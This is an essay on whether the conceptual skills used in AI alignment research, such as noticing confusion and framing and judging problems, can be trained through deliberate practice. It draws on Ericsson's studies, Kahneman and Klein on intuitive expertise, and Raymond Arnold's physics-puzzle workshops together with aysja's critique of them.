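# Can conceptual alignment skills be trained by deliberate practice?

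## What deliberate practice requires, and what conceptual alignment researchers need to learn

In deliberate practice, a teacher designs exercises to improve a specific part of a learner's performance. The learner repeats them at the edge of his or her ability and gets immediate feedback. The psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and two colleagues introduced the term in 1993, in a study of young musicians in Berlin. Psychologists have since looked for it in chess, sport, medicine and school teaching.

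AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of this work is experimental, but conceptual alignment research uses argument, definition and theory. Much of it consists of working out what the question is. Researchers ask, for example, what it would mean for a machine to have a goal, or what properties an AI system would need in order to accept correction from its designers.

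Lack of feedback is an obvious obstacle to getting better at conceptual alignment research. A violinist hears a wrong note at once, but a researcher who has framed a question badly may not find out for years, and colleagues may disagree about whether the framing was bad. People inside and outside the field have tried to supply the missing feedback through such means as puzzles with an answer key, prize contests and a mentor's ratings. Whether any of this amounts to deliberate practice depends on what deliberate practice requires and what the researcher needs to learn.

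### Deliberate practice and purposeful practice

Experience improves people's skills much less reliably than one would expect. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer, 1993) collects cases of people who had done a job for years and had stopped improving well short of what they could do. Typesetters with about ten years' experience raised their performance by 58 to 97 per cent within twenty weeks once a bonus scheme rewarded it. Experienced Morse code operators improved dramatically when a promotion depended on it.

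Hours alone did not explain improvement, so Ericsson and his two colleagues reviewed a century of laboratory research on learning. They concluded that people improve when they want to improve and attend to the task, the task fits what they already know, they get "immediate informative feedback and knowledge of results", and they repeat the same or similar tasks. Without adequate feedback, even highly motivated people barely improve. Ericsson and his colleagues added a teacher to these conditions, because there are more ways to go wrong as a skill grows more complex, and someone has to diagnose the errors and decide when the learner is ready for something harder. They used "deliberate practice" to mean the exercises that such a teacher designs for the student to do alone between lessons.

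Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) distinguish deliberate practice from play, which people do for its own sake, and from work. Work offers less repetition. A batter may face five to fifteen pitches in a three-hour baseball game, of which one or two test a particular weakness, but several hundred in three hours with a dedicated pitcher. Work also discourages experiment, because mistakes cost money and people fall back on the methods they trust. By this standard, a researcher who writes papers for a living is working, not practising, even if the papers are hard.

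Ericsson and Harwell (2019) later spelled out the definition as four criteria in *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*. First, a well-qualified teacher trains the learner individually. Second, the teacher can communicate a goal, and the learner can hold it in mind while practising. Third, the teacher knows an exercise that leads towards the goal and gives immediate feedback on each attempt. Fourth, the learner can make repeated, revised attempts. For example, a music student imagines how a passage should sound, plays it, hears the difference and tries to correct it on the next attempt.

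Few activities outside music pass all four tests, so Ericsson used a second term, purposeful practice, for what a learner does to improve without a teacher who knows proven methods. *Not All Practice Makes Perfect*, a Nautilus excerpt from Ericsson and Robert Pool's popular book *Peak* (2016), lists its features as a specific goal, full attention, feedback, and a task just beyond what the learner finds comfortable. Its main example is Steve Faloon, an undergraduate whom Ericsson hired in the late 1970s to memorise random digits read to him at one per second. After each correct answer the next string was one digit longer, and after each error it was two digits shorter, which kept Faloon at his limit. He began at about seven digits and reached 82 after more than two hundred sessions. No teacher could have shown him how, because it had never been done before.

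Ericsson defined deliberate practice narrowly. According to the software designer Andy Matuschak's online notes on *Peak*, Ericsson and Pool hold that managers and engineers cannot do deliberate practice because no objective criteria identify the superior performers. Matuschak adds that this claim makes no sense to him. Commoncog's *The Problems with Deliberate Practice*, an essay by a blogger who tried to apply the method to writing and management, quotes a passage from *Peak* that distinguishes classical music, mathematics and ballet, which have broadly accepted training methods, from pop groups, crossword solving and folk dancing, which have none.

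Conceptual alignment research is in the same category as crosswords. Its subject matter often resembles mathematics, but it has no graded set of exercises and no agreed measure of who is good at it. Ericsson's definition alone therefore rules out training it by deliberate practice.

Purposeful practice, which doesn't require a teacher, is still available and may be nearly as good. When Ericsson and Harwell pooled the studies they trusted, performance correlated at 0.56 with hours of practice under a coach or teacher and at 0.51 with hours of purposeful practice, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But their examples of purposeful practice, such as chess, Scrabble, darts and running, are all activities with a score, and they excluded every study that lacked a sound measure of performance. Their result suggests that a learner can do without a teacher when performance is scored,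 but it gives no evidence that a learner can do without both a teacher and a score.

Ericsson and Pool give advice for fields with no deliberate practice: find the expert performers, work out what makes them good, and build exercises from that. Matuschak records that they concede experts are hard to identify where nobody measures performance objectively.

### Six conditions

Six conditions make it possible to compare one training scheme with another.

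1. A defined task: the trainee can tell what to do and what doing it well would look like.
2. Repetition at the right difficulty: there are many instances of the task, and they sit near the limit of what the trainee can manage.
3. Prompt feedback: the trainee learns the result while the reasoning behind the attempt is still fresh.
4. Accurate feedback: what the trainee hears about the attempt is true.
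5. Feedback that shows what to change: the trainee learns where the attempt went wrong, and something about how to mend it.
6. Gains that carry over to the real work.

The first five restate Ericsson, though he does not divide them in this way. The sixth is an addition. Ericsson had little need of it, since violinists practise what they will perform. An alignment researcher who practises on physics problems or old philosophical disputes is relying on the improvement to transfer to alignment work, and such transfer has generally been poor. Ericsson and colleagues report that experts remember briefly shown material from their own field far better than other people do, but lose this advantage when the material is randomly rearranged. Even within music, transfer is inconsistent. In one small study that Ericsson and Harwell describe, pianists' ability to play an unfamiliar score at sight correlated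 significantly with their hours of accompanying other musicians (0.63), but not with their hours of deliberate practice (0.32).

Feedback can be accurate without showing a trainee what to change. Faloon always knew whether he had recalled a string of digits correctly, but when he got stuck at 22 digits, knowing that he was wrong didn't help him improve. He then noticed that he could hold five groups of four digits but kept confusing their order. He switched to a mixture of groups of three and groups of four, and reached 34 digits before getting stuck again. Trainees who can diagnose their own errors in this way can manage with being told only whether they were right, but beginners usually need more. In another study that Ericsson and Harwell cite, researchers filmed children aged seven to nine practising music alone. The children did not recognise their mistakes and played the piece through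 a few times with essentially no improvement. Similarly, a person who cannot yet tell a confused argument from a clear one is badly placed to practise conceptual work alone.

### When experience can be trusted

Ericsson studied fields where there was little doubt that the feedback was correct. For fields where there is doubt, the best guide is *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009). The two psychologists expected to disagree, because Klein had spent his career documenting the good intuitions of firefighters and nurses, while Kahneman had studied how people's intuitions go wrong. They agreed that a skilled intuition is an act of recognition, in which something in the situation calls up a pattern from memory that supplies the answer. Such an intuition should be trusted only if the environment is valid, meaning that the cues a person can observe are reliably related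 to what turns out to be true, and the person has had an adequate opportunity to learn those cues.

Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that an infant was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Researchers who questioned them closely about particular cases found that they were relying on real signs, a few of them opposite to the signs in adults. Long-range political forecasters don't meet the first condition. In a fifteen-year study, Philip Tetlock found that highly educated experts predicted no better than untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the environment, since large historical developments are too complex for anyone to forecast.

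An environment can have high validity in their sense even when its outcomes are uncertain. Poker does, because a good player learns to find favourable bets. Many of those bets lose, but players with better judgement come out ahead over enough hands.

How an intuition feels does not show whether it is reliable. As a young man, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could predict how each would do. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were nearly worthless, yet the feeling persisted. He and Klein argue that confidence often comes from the internal consistency of the information a person has, and flimsy information can be very consistent. This matters a great deal for work that aims to produce a coherent account of a hard problem, because a neat but bad framing can make everything seem to fall into place just as a good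 one does.

Experience can also teach the wrong lesson. The psychologist Robin Hogarth called environments where this happens "wicked", and called environments "kind" if their feedback is plentiful and accurate enough for experience to teach the right lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat his example of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues, and his predictions kept coming true because he did not wash his hands between patients and so infected them. A research community that pursues only the ideas its senior members like runs a milder version of the same risk, because the ideas they dislike never get the work that might have shown them to be good.

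Conceptual alignment researchers probably develop real expertise in some parts of their work but not others. Kahneman and Klein cite a 1992 review by James Shanteau that lists mathematicians, physicists and chess masters among the professions with real expertise, and clinical psychologists, stockbrokers and intelligence analysts among those where experienced people perform poorly. Some professions are on both lists. Auditors, for instance, may judge accounts receivable well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is the rule. A conceptual researcher's expertise is likely to be fractionated too, with sound judgement about whether a proof goes through and much less reliable judgement about whether the theorem was worth proving.

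### How much practice explains

The standard estimate of how far practice accounts for skill comes from Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014), *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions*, which combined 157 effect sizes from studies with more than 11,000 participants. In games, differences in the amount of practice were associated with 26 per cent of the differences in performance between people. The share was 21 per cent in music, 18 per cent in sports, 4 per cent in education and less than 1 per cent in professions.

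Ericsson disputed the last figure, which at face value is bad news, since research is a profession. His main complaint was that Macnamara and her colleagues had defined deliberate practice too broadly. They had counted any structured activity that people undertake to improve, so according to Ericsson and Harwell their data included nurses' hours at lectures and athletes' hours watching their sport on television. *The Relationship Between Deliberate Practice and Performance in Sports* (Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick, 2016), a later meta-analysis, again put the share for sport at 18 per cent. Ericsson answered it in *Summing Up Hours of Any Type of Practice* (2016), where he again insisted on individual practice with tasks that a supervising teacher selects. Macnamara, Moreau and Hambrick replied in *How Important Is Deliberate Practice?* (2016) that "contradictions, omissions, and errors"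 undercut his criticism.

Ericsson and Harwell then went back through the 2014 collection and kept only the studies that had a reproducible measure of performance, practice that aimed at that performance, and a separate count of solitary or individually supervised practice. Among the survivors the average correlation between practice and performance was 0.54. Squaring it gives the share of variance, about 29 per cent, against 14 per cent for the original collection as a whole. They went on to correct for unreliable measurement. People remember their past practice imperfectly, and performance varies from day to day, so the observed correlation understates the true one. The correction divides the share by the product of the two reliabilities, which they set at 0.6 for practice and 0.8 for performance:

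0.54² ÷ (0.6 × 0.8) ≈ 0.61

So practice now appears to explain 61 per cent. That figure depends heavily on the 0.6, a reasonable guess about how well people recall practice from years before. Using 0.8 instead would give about 46 per cent.

The Commoncog essay objects more generally that the theory risks becoming circular, because practice can be labelled deliberate when it works and not when it fails. Ericsson and Harwell partly answer this objection by stating their criteria and giving a reason for every exclusion, but they chose the criteria after the results were published. Debatin and colleagues (2023) sided with Ericsson on narrower grounds, arguing that the meta-analyses underestimate the effect because they ignore whether the practice was tailored to the individual.

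No study of a profession met the criteria in Ericsson and Harwell's reanalysis, so they hold that nobody has yet measured how much practice matters in the professions. Their opponents find that it explains almost nothing there. Neither side offers evidence that deliberate practice improves professional judgement, let alone research. Even the higher figures are correlations, and people with a gift for something may well practise it more.

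In a meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi (1996) found that feedback improved performance on average but made it worse in more than a third of cases. Their explanation was that feedback tends to help when it directs people's attention to the task and tends to lose its effect as it directs their attention to themselves. "This definition fails when the system has two goals" is a comment about the task, while "You don't have the taste for this" is about the person. A young field in which a few senior people judge the newcomers has many opportunities for the second kind of comment.

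### The skill to be learned

The clearest name for what conceptual researchers do is "deconfusion", a term from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has worked on the theory of alignment for longer than almost anyone. In MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its director, explains this aim as making it possible to think about a topic "without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense".

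Soares's example is infinity. A ten-year-old learns that eight plus infinity is infinity, and asks what happens if you subtract infinity from both sides, which seems to show that eight equals zero. Soares says that his thoughts about this at that age only rearranged his confusion, and that the best mathematicians of 1700 were no better off.

Mathematicians resolved this in the nineteenth century, thanks mainly to Georg Cantor, by asking what "the same size" means. For Cantor, two collections have the same size if their members can be paired off with none left over. If we add eight new objects to the whole numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can pair the new objects with the numbers 1 to 8, the old 1 with 9, the old 2 with 10, and so on for ever. Nothing is left over, so adding eight didn't change the size, and the first half of the child's puzzle is true. The mistake was in the subtraction. Removing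 all the whole numbers from the whole numbers leaves nothing, removing only those above 8 leaves eight, and removing the even ones leaves infinitely many. Each time, we remove an infinite collection of the same size from the same starting collection, so "infinity minus infinity" has no single answer and can't be subtracted from both sides.

Deconfusion of this kind is valuable partly because others can then think clearly without repeating the work. Soares could think clearly about infinity at twenty because Cantor had already worked out the concepts. He argues that alignment is still largely at the stage before such work has been done. For example, it is hard to explain what it means for a system to reason "about the real world", though some dangers seem to begin when a system does. The chess program Deep Blue seems to have posed no danger of taking over the world because it reasoned only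 about a chessboard. A hunter-gatherer whose picture of the forest is full of spirits does reason about the real world, but it is hard to say what that picture has that a model of a chessboard lacks. Soares offers no answer. He thinks the questions are probably confused, and that "precisely naming a problem is half the battle".

The infinity example also shows that deconfusion involves several abilities, which a person might have in very different measure.

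Researchers first need to learn to notice when they are confused. A child who subtracts infinity from both sides of an equation and is bothered by the result has noticed a confusion, which many adults would not do. Soares says that if someone pressed him to explain what he means by "optimization", he would have to take care not to talk nonsense, and he concludes that he is still confused about something related to it.

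The next ability is generating framings, or finding other ways to put the question. For example, "How big is infinity?" leads nowhere, but someone thought to ask instead when two collections have the same size, which leads to set theory.

Someone then has to judge the framings. Size could be defined by pairing off or by the older principle that a whole is always larger than any of its parts. The two conflict for infinite collections, because all the whole numbers can be paired with the even ones alone. Choosing between them before their consequences are known takes what researchers call taste, their judgement about which problems, ideas and next steps are worth pursuing.

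The last step is to check the consequences of choosing pairing as the definition. One consequence to check is whether addition still works. Another is whether all infinite collections turn out to be the same size, which would make the definition useless. Cantor proved that they don't, by showing that no pairing can match the whole numbers with all the points on a line.

The four abilities meet the six conditions to very different degrees. Checking consequences comes closest, because exercises with proofs and counterexamples have clear right and wrong answers, and a student can do dozens of them in a week. People get some feedback on noticing confusion, at least when a contradiction comes to light. Generating framings is easy to repeat, but the number a person produces doesn't show how good the framings are.

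The remaining skill is judging framings, and feedback on it is easier to get if people readily recognise a good framing once somebody has found it. Some insights are easy to recognise in this way. In a word test that Kahneman and Klein mention, people must find a single word that goes with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few can do it quickly, but everyone accepts "sky" when told. If framings were like that, a trainee could test them by showing them to other people. Soares gives a less encouraging example from history. Michael Faraday worked for years from intuitions about electricity and magnetism that he could pass on only through hundreds of pages of laboratory notes, until James Clerk Maxwell found the mathematics for them. Soares also writes that most outsiders would probably see no practical interest in MIRI's own research, and that for the time being one must discern its progress mainly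 through abstract arguments, with only weak support from demonstrations. Someone learning to judge framings at MIRI in 2018 could have learned what colleagues thought of a framing, but would have had to wait a long time for any further evidence of whether it was good.

Ericsson and colleagues describe three phases on the way to expert performance: playful introduction, years of instruction and practice, and full-time commitment. They add a fourth, in which eminent people go beyond what their teachers know. They observe that children who are prodigies at mental arithmetic often do not become notable mathematicians, because adult achievement in mathematics reflects insight into the structure of problems, and the children had practised calculation. They recognised that their theory is less developed for the fourth phase, and they describe no exercises for it. Conceptual alignment researchers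 have to work in something like this phase from the start, because their field has so little settled knowledge to master first.

Alex Altair, an alignment researcher on the mathematical side of the field, wanted to plan a training regime around deliberate practice but could not see how. Altair considered splitting research into smaller skills, but the textbook problems in mathematics and physics that best suited the method might not be worth the time, and feedback on a weekly essay might come too slowly. Chess and piano students soon find out what the right move or note was, but in alignment research, Altair observed, feedback takes extremely long to arrive, and one almost never knows the correct action in advance, or even just after acting.

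## Physics puzzles with an answer key

Raymond Arnold, who works on the LessWrong forum's software and posts there as Raemon, ran into the same obstacle as Altair and treated it as a design problem. If learners can't get quick feedback from alignment research, they can practise on something that provides it and then work back towards the research in stages. In *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* (2023), he predicts that people can learn to think better even about confusing subjects with poor feedback, provided they learn to invent ways of getting feedback and then practise.

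Arnold began with *Thinking Physics*, a textbook of multiple-choice questions. Each page describes a physical situation, and the reader has to predict what happens next. A reader who knows little mathematics can usually reason out the answer. Arnold chose the book because it was available, and he expected to replace it with something better.

### One puzzle, from first guess to review

*Exercise*, a companion post, describes the routine. A trainee thinks about the puzzle alone for twenty minutes, works on it with a partner for twenty more, and then spends twenty discussing with the partner how they approached it. Before looking up the answer, the trainee writes down a probability for every option and tries to reach 95 per cent on one. Arnold uses 95 per cent as a rough sign that no major confusion is left, beyond the general worry of having missed something.

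One puzzle he recommends is "The Expansion of Nothing". A metal disc has a round hole in the middle, and you heat the disc until the metal expands by one per cent. Does the hole get larger, get smaller or stay the same?

Most people first think that the metal swells into the hole and makes it smaller. A trainee might start with 65 per cent on "smaller", 20 on "larger" and 15 on "the same", which is far enough from 95 that they need to keep thinking. They could try an extreme case by imagining the disc shaved down to a ring of single atoms around the hole. Heat pushes each atom further from its neighbours, so the ring gets longer, and a longer ring encloses a bigger hole. This supports "larger", but the real disc is thick, and perhaps the outer metal squeezes the inner metal inwards, so the trainee might now put 80 per cent on "larger".

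The trainee next imagines a disc with no hole, only a circle drawn where the hole would be. Heating enlarges the whole disc evenly, like a photograph, so the circle also grows by one per cent. The metal inside the circle isn't holding the rest apart, because all of it has expanded in proportion. Cutting out the middle therefore moves nothing else, and leaves a hole one per cent wider than the original circle. The other answers are now hard to believe. For the hole to shrink, the metal around its rim would have to get shorter when heated. The trainee writes down 97 per cent confidence that the hole grows, then looks up the answer and finds that it does.

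The trainee then reviews the attempt, which Arnold considers more important than getting the answer. He graded himself partly on whether he was right, but mainly on whether he had learned something new about how to think. The trainee might note that the first guess came from looking at one edge of the metal and ignoring the rest, and that considering a single ring gave the direction but left a gap in the reasoning. The notes can also mention getting tired, or disliking a problem for no obvious reason. The written probabilities help because someone who ranked "smaller" first and "the same" second, and finds both wrong, has learned that their whole picture was faulty.

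A commenter on *Feedbackloop-first Rationality* describes feedback by its speed, noise and richness, meaning how much information it carries. An archer sees where the arrow went within two seconds. High-frequency traders also get results quickly, but those results are very noisy. Online dating gives little information, since people learn only whether somebody replied and what they wrote, while a conversation in person gives much more. By these measures, feedback on the physics puzzles is fast and nearly free of noise, although one solver complained of having to guess which answer the author would consider correct. It carries little information, because learning which of three equally likely options is right gives log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

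Forecasting has the same weakness, and the commenter's remedy is to write out one's reasoning so that the result gives feedback on the whole chain of thought. Arnold's review does this for the puzzles, but the key covers only the answer. If the trainee concludes that the mistake was to look at one edge of the metal, nothing in the book confirms that this was the mistake, or that avoiding it would help next time.

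### From puzzles back to work

Arnold used three nested loops. In the innermost, he solved a puzzle, reviewed his work and chose the next puzzle. In a slower loop, he asked whether he was getting better at *Thinking Physics* puzzles at all. In the slowest, he asked whether he seemed to be getting better at his job, and which other exercises would help with the vague problems he met there. A trainee can run the first loop in an hour and the second in a few weeks, but the third takes months and depends on the trainee's impression of whether their work is improving.

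Arnold orders possible exercises from concrete to vague. Memorising a list of cognitive biases is at the concrete end, where success is easy to see but has little to do with research. The physics puzzles are a little vaguer, followed perhaps by week-long research projects, and the job itself is at the vague end. He had watched two organisations, the Center for Applied Rationality and Leverage Research, start from a vague ultimate goal and take a step or two towards something they could test. He was dissatisfied with the results, so he started from the concrete end. Within weeks he was working from both ends, because people who came to his trial workshops for a few days wanted to know how the puzzles related to their jobs.

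Another commenter in the same thread told Arnold that if a subject has reasonable feedback, practising it directly must be more efficient than practising physics and hoping to generalise. The commenter added that if the feedback is terrible, nobody can tell whether the physics helped. Arnold would accept the first point for anyone learning a single well-understood skill. The second point is a real difficulty, and his only answer to it is the outermost loop.

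Arnold makes a modest case for transfer. Learning arithmetic doesn't make a person better at unrelated skills, but arithmetic is useful wherever it applies, and one can separately learn to notice where that is. He thinks noticing confusion, or considering more than one hypothesis, works the same way. A sceptic who debated this with him in the comments on *Rationality Research Report* (2024) agreed that such habits turn up in many fields but expected them to offer almost no guidance on their own. The sceptic's example was the advice to break a skill into subskills, which yields far too many options until one knows the field well enough to discard most of them. Arnold had someone review the research on transfer and later said that a few things seemed to work, but hardly anyone had run good experiments on the kind of training he had in mind.

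### What Arnold and the participants found

Arnold spent about forty hours on the puzzles over two weeks. At the end he tested himself on five, aiming to get them all right, and got one wrong. He concluded that he had improved significantly but was not yet at 95 per cent.

Five puzzles are too few to show either thing, because Arnold's score is consistent both with being right 95 per cent of the time and with being right half the time. A solver with 95 per cent accuracy will miss at least one puzzle on 23 per cent of such tests (1 − 0.95⁵), and one with 50 per cent accuracy will get four or more right on 19 per cent of them (6 ÷ 32).

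His account of the experience is more informative than the score. In *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* (2024), he recalls that at first he would think until he felt fairly sure, look up the answer, and find he was wrong more often than not. Then on one puzzle he arrived at a model so clear that any other answer would have surprised him. After that he still made mistakes, mostly out of impatience, but he could tell when part of his model was vague.

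Solving physics puzzles with an answer key is a plausible way to practise noticing that one is still confused, which is one of the abilities deconfusion requires. Kahneman's assessments of officer candidates show that a feeling of clarity can be worthless. By checking the answer key dozens of times, a trainee can learn how often that feeling accompanies a correct answer. The feeling may not be as trustworthy when the subject is agency or deception. *Thinking Physics* contains only questions that have clear answers, so a trainee never meets a bad question that merely seems to have one.

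The best before-and-after comparison comes from a commenter on the original post, who applied the method to the puzzle game Snakebird. The commenter had finished the main levels in 2019 but not the bonus ones. A few levels into the new attempt, the bonus levels still seemed "absolutely impossible", but after thirty levels the commenter beat all six in about three days. This progress was measurable, but it was within one game, and the commenter had by then stopped following the method strictly. The commenter later tried the game on three other people. The one who did far better than the rest was a mathematician who had played few such games, so differences in ability may easily be larger than the effect of a few hours' training.

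A full-time version of the programme never started. Arnold's colleagues wanted to concentrate on the forum, he found no co-founder, and the people he most wanted to train could not spare the time. When he returned to the project in early 2024, he had lost enthusiasm for sheer practice, which had taken the best hours of his day and left him exhausted every evening. *Rationality Research Report* describes a search for skills that people could learn in a week and use at once, above all making much better plans. He still ran a one-day workshop on the physics puzzles for scholars at MATS, a programme that pairs newcomers to alignment research with mentors. He also tried other exercises on them, including graduate-level science questions and finding a bug in a small program without running it.

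Nine people came to a four-day workshop that spring, and two dropped out along the way. Participants rated it 5.5 on a seven-point scale where 4 meant about as worthwhile as whatever else they would have been doing, and on average they would have paid about $800. Willingness to pay is better evidence than praise, but it still measures what people thought they had gained. The one outcome Arnold could check himself was whether their plans changed, since he had asked for the plans beforehand. *"Fractal Strategy" workshop report* (2024) states that nobody made a major change to a long-term plan, though he was unsure whether one workshop could have achieved that.

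A research lead at Timaeus, an AI safety organisation, attended a shorter workshop that October and gave a fuller account in *Reflections on the Metastrategies Workshop* (2024). Besides *Thinking Physics*, participants worked on levels of Baba Is You, an unintuitive puzzle game, and had to plan the entire solution before touching anything. The research lead did three levels and only afterwards noticed the same blind spot in all of them, a habit of ruling out options too early. The review is meant to find recurrent errors like this, and the lead presumably makes this one at work too. The lead also guessed that applying the workshop's methods had saved some days of work, including expected future savings. That guess comes from an enthusiast who was already committed to deliberate practice before arriving.

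A colleague told Arnold that people either have the deep habits of mind that alignment research needs or they don't, and that great efforts to teach those habits fail. In a later discussion, a commenter who favours hard training could name only two acquaintances who had gone from unremarkable to reasonably impressive through deliberate practice: Nate Soares, the former MIRI director, and Alex Turner, another alignment researcher. Both had studied a great deal of technical material, made a habit of looking for concrete examples where others gloss over the details, and worked on their emotional obstacles. The commenter estimated that this took a year or two of full-time work spread over three to five years, which is roughly fifty to a hundred times Arnold's forty hours.

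Soares and Turner are two successes chosen from memory. We don't know how many other people tried the same thing and got nowhere, or how well these two would have done without it. We also can't separate the effect of practice in thinking from that of the mathematics they learned along the way. But if the commenter is right about how much practice is needed, a weekend workshop could be useless even if the method works, so its failure would be poor evidence against the method.

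### The randomised test

*Feedbackloop-first Rationality* includes a plan for a proper test. Arnold would choose several fields that are as different as possible. The problems would have definite answers and take between a couple of hours and a couple of days. A large group would work through the problems over some months, each person in a random order. While working, they would record whether they expected their current approach to succeed, and after each problem they would try to draw lessons that might apply in other fields. The main question is whether people who get a problem late in the programme do better on it than people who get it early.

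Suppose one of the problems is to work out why a bridge design fails. A randomly chosen half of the group get it in the second week, and the rest get it in the tenth. Both halves solve the same problem, and neither should be more talented, so if the later half do better, something in between has helped them. If they have encountered no engineering before the tenth week, the improvement must also have transferred from other fields, and whether that happens is what Arnold most wants to know.

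Several things could still distort the result. People improve at many tasks over several months without training, which is one reason Arnold also wanted a control group outside the programme. They also get used to the format. Some participants may drop out, as two of nine did from a four-day workshop. If the weaker ones leave, the people who meet a problem in the tenth week will be better than those who met it in the second. A researcher could address this by counting everyone originally assigned to each order. Arnold has also warned that someone who writes both the training and the tests may end up teaching to the test, and in *Rationality Research Report* he hoped that others would write questions in fields he knew nothing about.

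By February 2025 Arnold had not run the test. He said people kept telling him either that he should have done a randomised trial or that one would take too many resources. He still thought a trial was the right thing to aspire to, but he had come to care more about ways for people to track whether the practice was helping with their own jobs. A trial, he argued, gives an average for some class of people and can't tell any one of them whether the practice is worthwhile. This is true, but it is a weak reason for doing without the average, because people judging their own progress at a vague job face the same problem that led Arnold to use physics puzzles. The better excuse is that a trial would take months of many capable people's time. A reader who later nominated *Skills from a year of Purposeful Rationality Practice* for the forum's annual review was glad that Arnold had done the work, "even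 though it seems he hasn't continued it".

Even a positive result would have shown only that people can get better at new puzzles. The trial did not test whether they get better at research, where there is no answer key.

### Questions that arrive ready-made

The forum member aysja objected that the approach suits the wrong kind of work, engineering rather than early-stage science. A feedback loop, as engineers first conceived it, has a goal, a way to measure the distance from it, and a way to get closer. An engineer with a product in mind has all three. In the early stages of a science, nobody knows the goal, and the work is largely thinking of new possibilities. A *Thinking Physics* puzzle can't exercise this skill because someone has already formulated the right question and the trainee only has to answer it.

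Darwin is aysja's main example. When he sailed on the Beagle he assumed, like almost every other naturalist, that species were created separately and did not change. He did get feedback on other things. For instance, he predicted what the rocks would be like at a place before he got there, and aysja allows that this may have sharpened his eye for small differences. But he could not get feedback on a question he had not thought to ask. Even once he believed that species change, he took about a year and a half to work out why, and weekly checks would have shown little progress. A few months in he saw that breeders alter animals by selecting them. He took much longer to see that nature could do the selecting, an idea that came to him in a carriage shortly after he had read Malthus.

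Aysja thinks that early science requires people to hold on for years to a confusion they cannot explain. If they could state it well, the way forward would be much more obvious. Colleagues think the project is pointless, money is hard to get, and most people find being confused unpleasant. Researchers keep going because of a near-obsessive curiosity and a private sense that the lead is promising. A demand for feedback adds to the pressure to stop, so researchers will drop subjects in which they can't show results, or replace the confusion with the nearest concept somebody has already formalised and work on that instead. Alignment is vulnerable to this because nobody has precise, agreed definitions of intelligence, agency or deception.

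Arnold replied that he was writing about how to train people, not how they should conduct research. He agreed that nobody should choose research questions by how good the feedback is, and that physics puzzles are inadequate. He said he would regard the project as failing and probably give up if it had not produced much better exercises after six months. But he thought the harm aysja fears was already happening without him. People were drifting into experiments on existing AI systems because results there are easy to show, and neglecting the harder problems. The only alternative was to pick a direction, explore it for years and hope to turn out to have good taste. He wanted to give people a third option, a way to practise for open-ended work.

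Adam Scholl, a second critic in the thread, agreed with aysja and said that in practice people who attend to quick feedback end up working on trivial problems, and that what they learn probably carries over only to other trivial problems. But Scholl also brought up Michael Faraday, who got excellent feedback from his experiments and had excellent judgement about what to ask next. Scholl conceded that this counted against the view that the two generally trade off, and did not know what to make of it.

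Faraday's case makes more sense if feedback doesn't need a goal. Aysja notes elsewhere that Faraday did many of his experiments because they seemed interesting, and that his lectures on the candle consist mostly of pointing out something odd and asking what happens if we change it. A result could surprise him even when he had no goal in mind. This is compatible with Scholl's observation in another discussion that most of the important work that founded a field did involve feedback from the world, but often in forms that scientists of the day would not have recognised. Faraday's case therefore refutes the claim that quick feedback is bad for finding questions. It helps conceptual alignment researchers less, because when they change an argument about what it means for a machine to have a goal, they get no physical result to observe.

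So Arnold is right to grant the narrower half of aysja's objection, that puzzles with ready-made questions give no practice in finding questions. Other training might still teach that skill, and there is evidence from other fields that people can learn it. The claim of harm is much weaker as applied to training. Arnold's distinction between training and research answers it well, because the claim concerns what researchers do when funders and colleagues demand visible results, and forty hours of physics puzzles put nobody under that pressure.

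He has done less well by his own standard. More than a year after the exchange, people at his workshops were still solving *Thinking Physics* puzzles, though he had spent only some of that time on the project. Most of what he added, from Baba Is You to the graduate-level science questions, also gives the solver a fixed problem with a known answer. He sketched exercises in research taste, with questions and answers to be written by experts in several fields, but decided that they would take a very long time and might not work. He came closest to addressing aysja's concern with a puzzle on the first day of the spring 2024 workshop. It consisted of some dots and a grid with no stated goal, so the solver had to begin by deciding what would count as a solution.

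## Training people to find and frame problems

Since the 1960s, psychologists have studied the ability to find the question, which physics puzzles leave out. They call it problem finding or problem construction, and it covers much of what conceptual researchers mean by problem framing. There is fairly good evidence that some people do more of it than others, and that those people produce more original work. Teachers have also built it into courses, which seem to help on short tasks, though by less than their advocates long believed.

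### Drawing without an assignment

The psychologist Jacob Getzels distinguished presented problems from discovered ones. A presented problem comes with a question, a known method and a standard for judging the answer. The solver of a discovered problem has to supply all three. Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi later used this distinction against the economist Herbert Simon. Simon had written a program that reached famous discoveries within minutes, including the elliptical orbits of the planets, and he concluded that creativity was nothing more than fast problem solving. Csikszentmihalyi replied that Simon had given his program both the information and the method, whereas the original discoverers had to work out which information mattered.

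In the 1960s Getzels and Csikszentmihalyi tried to observe people discovering a problem. Their 1971 paper on the study opens Csikszentmihalyi's *The Systems Model of Creativity* (2014). The subjects were 31 male students in the later years of a leading Chicago art school. Each came alone to a studio where 27 objects lay on a table, including a bunch of grapes, a gear shift, an antique book and a velvet hat. He moved whichever objects he liked to a second table, arranged them, and drew until he thought the drawing was finished.

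An observer scored what each student did before he began to draw. One score was the number of objects he touched, and another was how rarely other students chose the same objects. A third was for exploration. A student got one point for simply carrying objects across, two for feeling an object's weight or holding it up to his eyes, three for experimenting with it, perhaps by folding the hat into a new shape, and five for doing both. The researchers then gave him a point for each score on which he was above the median, and used the total as their measure of problem finding at this stage. Three more scores covered the drawing: how late it took on its final structure, whether the student changed materials or rearranged the objects, and how much the picture differed from what was on the table.

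Five artists and critics rated the drawings without knowing who had made them. The total score for the stage before drawing correlated at 0.54 with originality and at 0.40 with overall aesthetic value. Its correlation with craftsmanship was 0.28, too small to rule out chance, so the students who explored more were not simply better at drawing. With only 31 students, the true correlation with originality could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.23 to 0.75.

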